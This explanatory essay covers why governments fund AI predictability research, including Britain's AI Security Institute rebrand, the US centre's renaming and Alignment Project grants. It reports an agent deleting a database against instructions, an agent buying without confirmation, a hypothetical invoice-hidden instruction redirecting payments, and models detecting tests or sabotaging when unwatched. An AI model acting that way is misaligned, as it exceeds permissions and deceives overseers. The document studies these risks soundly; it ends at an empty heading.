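# Why governments pay for predictable AI: the national security case and its critics

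## What predictable AI means and why a state might pay for it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves predictably when it acts as its designers intended, including in situations where it was never tested. Its output can still vary. A translation program may word the same sentence differently each time and still be predictable, as long as every translation is right. Since early 2025, several governments, most visibly those of the UK and the US, have spent public money on research to make AI more predictable. The UK government announced one such fund in July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying it would help AI systems "behave predictably and as designed". It justified the spending on the grounds of national security and the benefits of using AI more widely.

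### Why a trained model is hard to foresee

Programmers spell out what ordinary software should do, but developers train modern AI models instead. They feed a model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the result as billions or trillions of adjusted numbers, with any one piece of information spread across many of them. An engineer therefore can't look up a line of code to find out what the model will do in a new situation.

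Training also scores a model on a stand-in for what the developer wants. The developer wants an accurate and helpful assistant, but the score may measure only how well the model guesses the next word of a text. Many different models could earn a good score. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body for advanced AI, wrote in February 2026 that it is hard to predict which of these models training will produce.

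Chance also makes AI less predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system usually picks among them partly at random. Developers can set this randomness to zero, but some variation remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness at zero wherever the provider allowed it. The results still varied because of small rounding differences that depend on things like how busy the servers are.

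Their measure of consistency gives an agent a score of (2*p* − 1)² on each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures out of five also give 1, so consistency alone is a poor stand-in for predictable behaviour. All the models scored modestly at best, and the larger ones were often no more consistent than the smaller ones. Overall reliability, which also covered how well agents coped with rewording and faults and how well they judged their own chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal.

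When nobody can read a machine's internal workings, the usual remedy is to test it, but tests cover only some situations. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data or puts a harmful request into the past tense. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Aviation regulators can demand a numerical failure rate (the American target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours), but no developer of a large AI model can supply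 one.

### Four kinds of research

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which here means paying valid invoices rather than clearing the queue by the quickest means. *Interpretability* is research on using a model's internal workings to explain its behavior, so that an auditor could find out why the agent approved a particular bill. Interpretability is still immature. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers often cannot trace how a given input produces a given output, and that existing methods depend on large simplifying assumptions.

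*Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep behaving properly when someone tries to make it fail. A fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account, and a robust agent would ignore it. *AI control* is research on keeping a system's actions within limits even if its aims cannot be trusted. The hospital might cap the agent's payments and require a person to approve large ones, so that even an agent with bad aims could do little damage.

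The distinction between alignment and control affects what a funder buys. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes control as preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and alignment as designing systems that do not attempt them. Ministers use the word "alignment" more loosely. A later UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes it as "making sure AI acts as intended", which is close to predictable behaviour as a whole.

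### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm in general, while security concerns harm from an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from communications to show why the two need different defences. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, to guard against accidental errors. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can intercept the message, rewrite it and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

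Uses of the word "safety" still vary. Lin and colleagues would reserve it for unintended harm, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly traces safety failures to the model's "inabilities" and security failures to malicious actors. By contrast, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that almost all of the field uses a broad conception that covers accidents, misuse and other harms. Bengio and colleagues also count malicious misuse under safety. The broad sense is more convenient for discussing public spending, since governments fund work on both accidents and attacks.

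The term "national security" adds another complication because it refers to who is harmed without specifying who causes the harm. For example, an electricity grid failure caused by a malfunctioning AI controller is a national security problem even though no enemy is involved.

### The security argument and the trust argument

The national security case for public funding has three premises and a conclusion.

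1. Nobody can reliably predict how advanced AI systems will behave.
2. Systems that behave unpredictably endanger the state and the services it depends on.
3. Firms, left to themselves, will not pay for enough of the research that would make these systems predictable.
4. Therefore the state should pay for some of it.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came close to making this whole argument in the July 2025 announcement. He called alignment urgent and "under-resourced", and warned that highly capable systems with the wrong aims could act beyond human control.

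The evidence that AI behaviour is hard to predict is strong. Whether this endangers a state depends on where the systems are used, since an agent that runs part of a water supply could do more harm than a chatbot that invents a fact. The claim about firms is economic and is the most contestable of the three. The case for government funding also assumes that money will produce progress, which officials seldom state. If the field lacks ideas more than funds, a government could spend heavily and remain just as exposed.

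Grants are not necessarily the best response. A state could instead make developers pay for the damage their systems do, which would give them their own reason to fund the research. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can achieve this, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is split among the developer, the firm that builds the application and the user. That uncertainty is a reason to fund research in the meantime, but a weaker reason to do so without also changing the law.

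A separate argument, based on trust, is that people and firms hold back from AI because they do not trust it, so safety research will increase its use and with it growth. The UK government said in July 2025 that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". The trade publication GovConExec reported that in February 2026 David Lammy, then the deputy prime minister, credited "strong safety foundations" with putting Britain in a position to start realising the technology's benefits. Only evidence on trust and adoption can settle whether customers behave this way.

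The two arguments for spending are independent and can conflict. The security argument could be sound even if safety research never persuaded a firm to buy an AI product. People might also come to trust a system because of reassuring announcements, even though it had become no more predictable. Wider use would then increase the danger on which the security argument is based.

### Three dangers under one heading

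Officials often conflate three dangers of AI that call for different remedies. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in a cyberattack. *Misbehaviour* is harm or unauthorised action that comes from the system itself, without anyone's instruction. In two cases cited by Rabanser and colleagues, an AI assistant from the software firm Replit deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user. *Loss of control* is the extreme form of misbehaviour, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

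The remaining danger is that AI systems will be too unreliable for defence or public services to use. Work then goes undone, or an agency uses the system anyway and something goes wrong. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) concentrates on the second problem. It argues that large general-purpose models in defence must meet the same assurance standards as other safety-critical systems, and that lowering those standards to speed up military use would harm American security. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence.

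The British announcement of July 2025 merges several concerns. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, moved within a few sentences from protecting the public against "the most serious risks" to making AI "more reliable, more trustworthy" and better at delivering growth. In the same document, Irving discussed systems that escape human control.

Research on predictable behaviour bears most directly on misbehaviour, which alignment and control aim to prevent. It helps only partly against misuse. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is a better tool for everyone, including criminals. If its designers intended it to refuse criminal requests, adversarial robustness makes the refusals harder to get around. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards much more easily, and the developer cannot recall it. Worrying only about misuse is a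 mistake, which the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares to asking who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

The research helps with unreliable systems if it addresses reliability itself, which is a different problem from alignment. Rabanser and colleagues left both adversarial attacks and value alignment out of their study, and they caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own chances of success while pursuing goals that are not its user's. Likewise, a breakthrough in alignment theory might greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI but do very little for a ministry that needs its benefits assistant to give the same claimant the same answer twice.

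### Why a firm might decline research worth paying for

The claim that firms will spend too little rests on the economic idea of a public good, which people can use without leaving less for others and can't easily be kept from using. A stable climate is the standard example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that much safety knowledge is also a public good. A better interpretability method, once published, influences practice across the field, so the firm that paid for it gets only part of the benefit.

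In an invented example, a research project costs 30 and is worth 100 to society, including 20 to the firm that would carry it out. Society would gain 70, but the firm would lose 10, so it declines. A grant of just over 10 would change its decision. With a grant of 11, the firm gains 1, everyone else pays 11 for benefits worth 80, and the state avoids paying the full 30.

Competition between firms does not solve the problem. Suppose five rival developers shared the whole benefit of 100 equally, receiving 20 each. They could split the cost at 6 each and all profit. But each would profit more by letting the other four pay, which economists call free-riding, and if all five reason that way the project never starts. Bengio and colleagues add that a firm delaying a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

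The objection is that developers already profit from reliable products, because customers pay for systems that work. Bengio and colleagues themselves report that AI systems generally became more reliable in 2025 and that firms deployed far more of them as a result. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had become markedly better at judging their own chances of success and kept to rules much more often, and took this as a sign that developers had deliberately trained for both. Some firms also contribute money to the public effort. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the British fund, according to the UK government.

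In the example, this means the firm's own benefit may be higher than 20. If it is 35, the firm will do the research without help, and the same grant pays for no additional research.

| Firm's own benefit | Grant | Does the research happen? | Firm's net gain | Everyone else's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 11 | Yes | 1 | 69 |
| 35 | 0 | Yes | 5 | 65 |
| 35 | 11 | Yes | 16 | 54 |

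In the last row, the grant only moves 11 from taxpayers to the firm. The state cannot observe the firm's true benefit, and a firm that hopes for a grant has an incentive to understate it.

The shortfall is therefore partial and probably uneven. A developer can sell a model that invents fewer facts, but it is much harder to profit from a method that rivals will copy, or from reducing the risk of a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers. The case for public money is strongest there. Consistency has barely improved, even though customers would surely pay for agents that succeed every time. This suggests that some of the work is difficult as well as underfunded, so slow progress doesn't reliably show where funding is missing. Work that firms would fund themselves is also hard to separate from work that needs public money. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety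 techniques are often closely tied to techniques that make a system more capable, so a safety grant may pay for a better product that the firm would have built anyway.

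## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute, February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It kept the initials AISI, and Kyle said its work would stay the same. Several research groups doubted this and disagreed with the government about which harms a public institute should study.

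### The institute before Munich

The previous government founded AISI in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". By early 2025 its remit covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures work.

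In the same week as the Munich speech, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios quoted the remark when it reported that the institute would be renamed. Britain and the US then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

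Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the refusal and the new name together as a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. The timing fits that reading but does not prove it, since the US did not rename its institute until June and Kyle had other reasons to give.

### What the government announced

The UK government announced the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also introduced a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home office, the interior ministry. The team's first subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. The government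 added that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle based part of his argument on AISI's tests. In 2024, AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks that get round its safeguards. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, whether open (which anyone can download) or closed. The government would share the results with allies but not discuss them in public. Developers would not need to pass the tests before selling a model in Britain.

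Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said the new name better described the institute's work and matched what the public would expect of such a body, though he gave no evidence of what the public expected. He also said that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that other schemes in his department dealt with bias and discrimination. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely. Neither has an obvious connection with freedom of speech.

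The government made the trust argument alongside the security argument. Kyle told the Munich audience that businesses "will only use these technologies if they can trust them", and the government predicted in its press release that the institute would raise public confidence and so increase the use of AI across the economy. In the same release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services.

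### The objections

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, feared that the government would stop addressing wider harms. The journalist Mark Say quoted its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that protecting national security is an essential duty and welcomed fast action on criminal misuse. But he said people still needed AI to be safe and trustworthy, and someone still had to study its effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He was most concerned about bias, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and produce discriminatory outcomes. Kyle's letter later cited the same report on a different danger, harm from the models themselves.

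Birtwistle also used the trust argument against the government, warning that after scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, inaction could turn the public against the technology. If people avoid AI because they expect it to treat them unfairly, an institute that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks will do little to change their minds.

The government's best answer is that other officials were already working on bias, but this is a good answer only if those officials can examine frontier models as closely as AISI can. Kyle described AISI as the largest government team of its kind in the world and said it had working relationships with the leading developers. The letter to Onwurah did not explain how the Fairness Innovation Challenge would get similar expertise or access.

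Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, raised a related worry that if the government took no interest in the data developers use for training, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had almost the opposite concern. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier models. These models have security weaknesses that developers cannot easily patch, and an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. A superficial test "under the banner of security" could therefore make a model look ready for military use when it was not. Khlaaf called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

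Neither Kyle nor the press release proposed any military use. They described the joint work as assessing risks, which Khlaaf welcomed. The point about industry is harder to answer. AISI gets much of its access through cooperation with developers, and on the day the government announced its agreement with Anthropic, the company's chief executive promised to keep working closely with AISI on evaluations. Ending that cooperation would make the institute more independent, but it might leave it with less to test.

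The Center for AI Policy, another American group, made the objection that bears most directly on predictable behaviour. "Security" usually implies an adversary, and every harm on the government's new list had a clear perpetrator: someone builds the biological weapon, launches the cyberattack or commits the fraud. Nobody need intend any harm for an AI system to malfunction while it is running an electricity grid or trading in a financial market. The group therefore called the change a potentially dangerous narrowing, although it considered the name itself unimportant. (Chinese, it pointed out, has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.)

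The press release supports this reading, because it mentioned no harm that an AI system might cause by itself. But loss of control remained part of AISI's work. In a speech the same day, Kyle said that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The letter to Onwurah repeated that risks might come from the models as well as from malicious people.

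The rest of the objection concerns more ordinary failures, such as a grid controller that malfunctions but that engineers can still switch off. This is neither misuse nor loss of control, and in his letter Kyle left such cases mainly to the department's work on AI assurance. The government may have had good reason to divide the work this way, but it means that the AI Security Institute, despite its name, does not necessarily cover every failure that would endanger national security.

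Some critics thought AISI was already too concerned with risk. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written by Bhatti for the Center for Data Innovation, proposed that the government create an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. The proposal conflicts with the trust argument. If firms are slow to adopt AI mainly because they do not know how to use it, practical help would bring more growth than safety research would.

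### How the work changed

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Both statements are too strong as descriptions of the whole remit, since Sunak had expressly included bias and Kyle expressly excluded it. They are more plausible as descriptions of priorities. If most of the institute's staff were already working on the gravest dangers, the government mainly dropped a promise to work on bias and ended little existing work.

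The work that AISI has described in public since then gives a partial test of the dispute.

| Kind of work | Before the change | After the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Sunak promised to include it | Kyle excluded it | Stopped |
| Crime | Part of the remit | A dedicated team, working with the Home Office | Grew |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Part of the remit | Tests of open and closed models from any country | Continued, with a wider range of models |
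| Effects on society | Part of the remit | Research on persuasion by AI | Continued in part |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Part of the remit | Alignment and control among the priority research areas | Grew |

The cyber research followed Kyle's instruction to test open models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

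AISI also ran large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the results in the journal *Science*. This research is closer to Sunak's concern with misinformation than to weapons or fraud, so the institute did not entirely stop studying AI's effects on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute was right about bias and partly right about the rest, since research on persuasion has little bearing on Birtwistle's questions about jobs, inequality and the environment.

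What the Center for AI Policy feared largely did not happen. AISI made alignment and control priority areas, and from July 2025 it also funded alignment research by outside scientists. This work addresses harm that has no human perpetrator. The new name may not have caused this growth, because AI agents became much more capable over the same period and any government might have responded the same way.

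Kyle had decided not to discuss the results of the security tests publicly, so AISI probably devotes more of its effort to national security than its published research shows.

The government has since broadened its language again. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by ...", a phrase that is not limited to security. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) referred to Britain's leadership on "AI safety and security".

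### The American institute loses "safety" too

The US government had its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Some members of Congress already wanted another name, and a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a title fairly close to the idea of predictable behaviour. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would instead rename the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

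Lutnick's reasons differed from those of Kyle, who wanted a name that emphasised national security. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example of this censorship in the statement.

The centre's new tasks were nevertheless largely about security. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten the nation, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider misuse a system) and work with the defence and intelligence agencies. Testing would depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

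The Center for AI Policy had urged in February that the American institute, whatever its name, should go on studying both misuse and faults in the technology itself. Lutnick's list included covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, and it left out loss of control. Even if the list was not exhaustive, a centre that concentrates on demonstrable risks has little reason to study the worst forms of loss of control, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The worry about narrowing therefore applies more to the American change than to the British one.

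Khlaaf's demand for independence also applies more strongly to the American centre. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the government and asked it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The same office therefore had to look for dangers in American companies' products and defend those companies' interests abroad.

In 2026 NIST removed the word "safety" from a second name, that of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had announced the consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, in 2023. On 29 May 2026 NIST confirmed that the group was now the NIST AI Consortium, with wider aims that included innovation, adoption and promoting AI developed in the US.

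Much of the consortium's technical work still concerns safety. One of its six task groups will develop tools to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements, which is a large part of behaving predictably. Another revives earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third, with "bias" in its title, is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. It will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack, so it does not replace the work on discrimination that Birtwistle wanted.

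US CAISI has since been renamed again. In autumn 2026, President Donald Trump's administration began replacing "AI" with "super intelligence", or "SI", across the government. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights at which the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI". According to its web page, the centre is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The description of its role opens almost exactly as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

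The US centre's resources limit it more than its name does. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. It had also stopped publishing findings on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

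The centre still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Developers can use such advice to improve their own tests, but Congress and the public cannot learn from it which models the centre has examined or what it found.

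## The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside scientists for research on alignment and control. In the press release, the UK government said the research would help AI systems "behave predictably and as designed", "unlock the full benefits of AI" and provide "strong national security foundations". The government supported some of these claims much better than others.

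### What the government argued and what it assumed

The government cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models were improving quickly, and concluded that today's methods of controlling AI would probably not be good enough for more capable systems. Quick improvement alone is not enough to support that conclusion, since a more capable model might also be better at following instructions. The Alignment Project offers some further support on its website, where it says that small-scale experiments already show signs that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine its intended objectives.

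The government wrote as if research paid for by the fund would lead to "solving alignment", but Irving, AISI's chief scientist, hoped only to "increase the chance" of a good outcome.

Kyle asserted a connection between alignment research and national security, and Irving came closest to explaining it by warning that misaligned systems could escape human control and harm the whole world. Neither named a British service at risk or a past incident. A danger to the world is a danger to Britain, but that doesn't explain why Britain should pay for the research instead of waiting for someone else to. The results will also help rival states, which would be a drawback for most security research but is an advantage here because Britain is safer if everyone's AI systems are aligned.

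The economic claim had the least support. The government called a lack of trust one of the largest barriers to using AI but cited no evidence. Even if that is right, alignment research would increase adoption only if it addressed the reasons for the distrust. A firm worried that AI will invent facts in its invoices may not be reassured by a theorem about superintelligence. In February 2026 the UK government made the more modest claim that partial progress on alignment would raise confidence and so support adoption.

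Irving's remark that the field is "under-resourced" was the only hint of why the state should pay for alignment research when firms could. The plan itself doesn't settle the question. Grants make sense for research that nobody can sell, but the government also invited venture capitalists to back "commercial alignment solutions", which makes sense only if some of the work can be sold.

### The fund and its money

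Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies could apply for cash, usually between £50,000 and £1 million. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits, since many experiments need more computing power than a university has. Private investors would provide venture capital.

The other partners at launch included the Canadian AI Safety Institute; two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA (which runs its own, larger AI safety programme); the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences; and Anthropic. The seven advisers included Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*; the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser; and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Goldwasser and another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees.

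Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal. According to The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance*, reviewers would judge whether each was relevant, feasible, original and likely to have practical results, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their plans with an expert before a separate panel assessed them.

The fund began with just over £15 million. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and others joined, raising the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and that AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average is £450,000 a project.

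AISI and ministers promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, The Alignment Project had closed applications and announced that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The project gave no reason, but in June members of the team that ran the fund had founded their own organisation, which may have left AISI short of people to run another round.

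### Energy Conserving Descent

The 60 projects range from the economics of incentives to Stanford scientist Ben Van Roy's mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. The project that addresses predictability most literally is by two other Stanford scientists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli.

A model's *loss*, the measure of its errors, is like height in a landscape with one direction for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard training procedures, called optimisers, work like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball comes to rest in one of a great many valleys, and nobody can tell beforehand which one. Models in two equally deep valleys can act differently in a new situation.

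Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, has no friction. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, compare it to a snowball that gets heavier as it descends. Its total energy stays the same, so it slows down as it gains mass and spends more of its time in low places. If its path is chaotic enough to wander through the whole landscape, physics gives the probability of finding it at any point Θ. In the simplest version this is

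*p*(Θ) ∝ (*F*(Θ) − *F*₀)^(−η*d*/2)

where *F*(Θ) is the loss at that point, *F*₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, *d* is the number of parameters and η is a setting the researcher chooses. With two parameters and η = 2, the exponent is −2, so a point with half the gap between *F* and *F*₀ is four times as likely. With ten parameters it is 1,024 times as likely.

There are also fewer low points than high ones. In *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023), De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein calculated that in a simple bowl-shaped valley the snowball will usually be a little above the bottom, and that a larger η brings it closer to the bottom. They found ECD competitive with standard optimisers on small and medium-sized problems.

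ECD did badly on transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. Silverstein and colleagues traced this to the component that determines how much each earlier word matters to the current one. Some sets of parameters there can rotate together without changing the model's output. The snowball can therefore spin in place, which takes energy away from the descent and prevents the chaotic wandering that the formula requires. They added random, untrained numbers that mark out one direction as special, so that rotating the parameters changes the output. With this change, ECD was competitive with one of the best standard optimisers on a model of 124 million parameters. They published this work shortly before AISI announced the grants, and the new project will test the method at larger scale.

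Deployed systems would become more predictable if researchers could train a large model with ECD many times and show that its behaviour in new situations varied as the theory predicts. That is a long way off, because frontier models are thousands of times larger and the formula depends only on the loss, so it gives the same probability to two models with equal losses even if one is honest and the other only seems honest during training. To predict how often each kind will emerge, researchers would have to work out how much of the loss landscape each occupies. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to study whether ECD can steer training towards aligned solutions, which is the part of the work that matters most for safety and has the least evidence so far.

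### Teaching principles instead of examples

Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation. One prominent response is *alignment midtraining*, in which developers train a model on many documents about the principles it should follow before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope the model will apply those principles in situations where it has seen no examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which received money from the Alignment Project, tested whether models do this.

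The researchers invented a trading world in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a voyage, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest ship. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who obey the charter, and then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest ship. When they later gave it cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

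Then they repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. Obedience fell to 13%. In conversation, however, the two models' answers were about equally accurate about the charter and equally supportive of it, so an auditor who only interviewed them would have missed the difference.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining on documents about a rule helps a model follow it without worked examples. They gave worked examples for five of the seven rules and tested the other two. Midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the large model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when they also removed demonstrations of the two rules from the midtraining documents.

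The finding does not by itself make any deployed system more predictable, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on midtraining to repair flawed examples. A training method that keeps a model to rules it has never seen demonstrated, even when some of its later training conflicts with them, would be a useful positive result. Publicly known methods do not currently achieve this, though Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better ones.

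### Counting failures too rare to see

A model that breaks a rule once in a million conversations would fail about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations, but ordinary tests would almost certainly find no failures. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, it takes about 3,000 passed tests to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, and about 3 million for one in a million.

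Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate such rates with statistical tools designed for rare events. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes these tools as underused in testing language models. One well-known tool divides a rare event into stages. If one conversation in 1,000 brings the model close to breaking a rule, and the model breaks it in one in 1,000 of those, the overall rate is one in a million. Testers can save the close calls and restart from them to measure each stage separately, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for complete failures.

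A reliable estimate would let a hospital compare two models, or let a regulator set a maximum failure rate, as aviation authorities do. This project is probably the closest of the four to practical use, because other fields already use these tools, as Jiang's research institute points out (Amii, 2026). It is also cheap, with a grant of $165,000 for one year and a possible second. The main difficulty is that any estimate applies only to the mix of conversations the testers sampled. A fraudster will look for the inputs most likely to cause failure, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

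### Models that recognise a test

A team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, is working on that last problem. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, and they will publish their tools openly. They plan to train "model organisms", models deliberately given a known fault, to check whether their methods find it. They will also develop probes, which look for signs in a model's internal activity that it has recognised a test, and ways of steering that activity. An evaluator could use a probe to find such a sign, steer the model to suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result overstated how well it behaves.

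The problem already affects real decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts how an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. AISI had a more encouraging result in one narrow setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish records of real coding work at AISI from records generated by their test software, and the models did hardly better than chance. But the researchers cautioned that their tests could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

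Evaluators need a way to show that a model they have never seen before behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Early versions of the tools exist, so the team could plausibly achieve this for some current models within the two years. Evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new generation, since a better model may detect clues that its predecessor missed.

### Is the fund too small?

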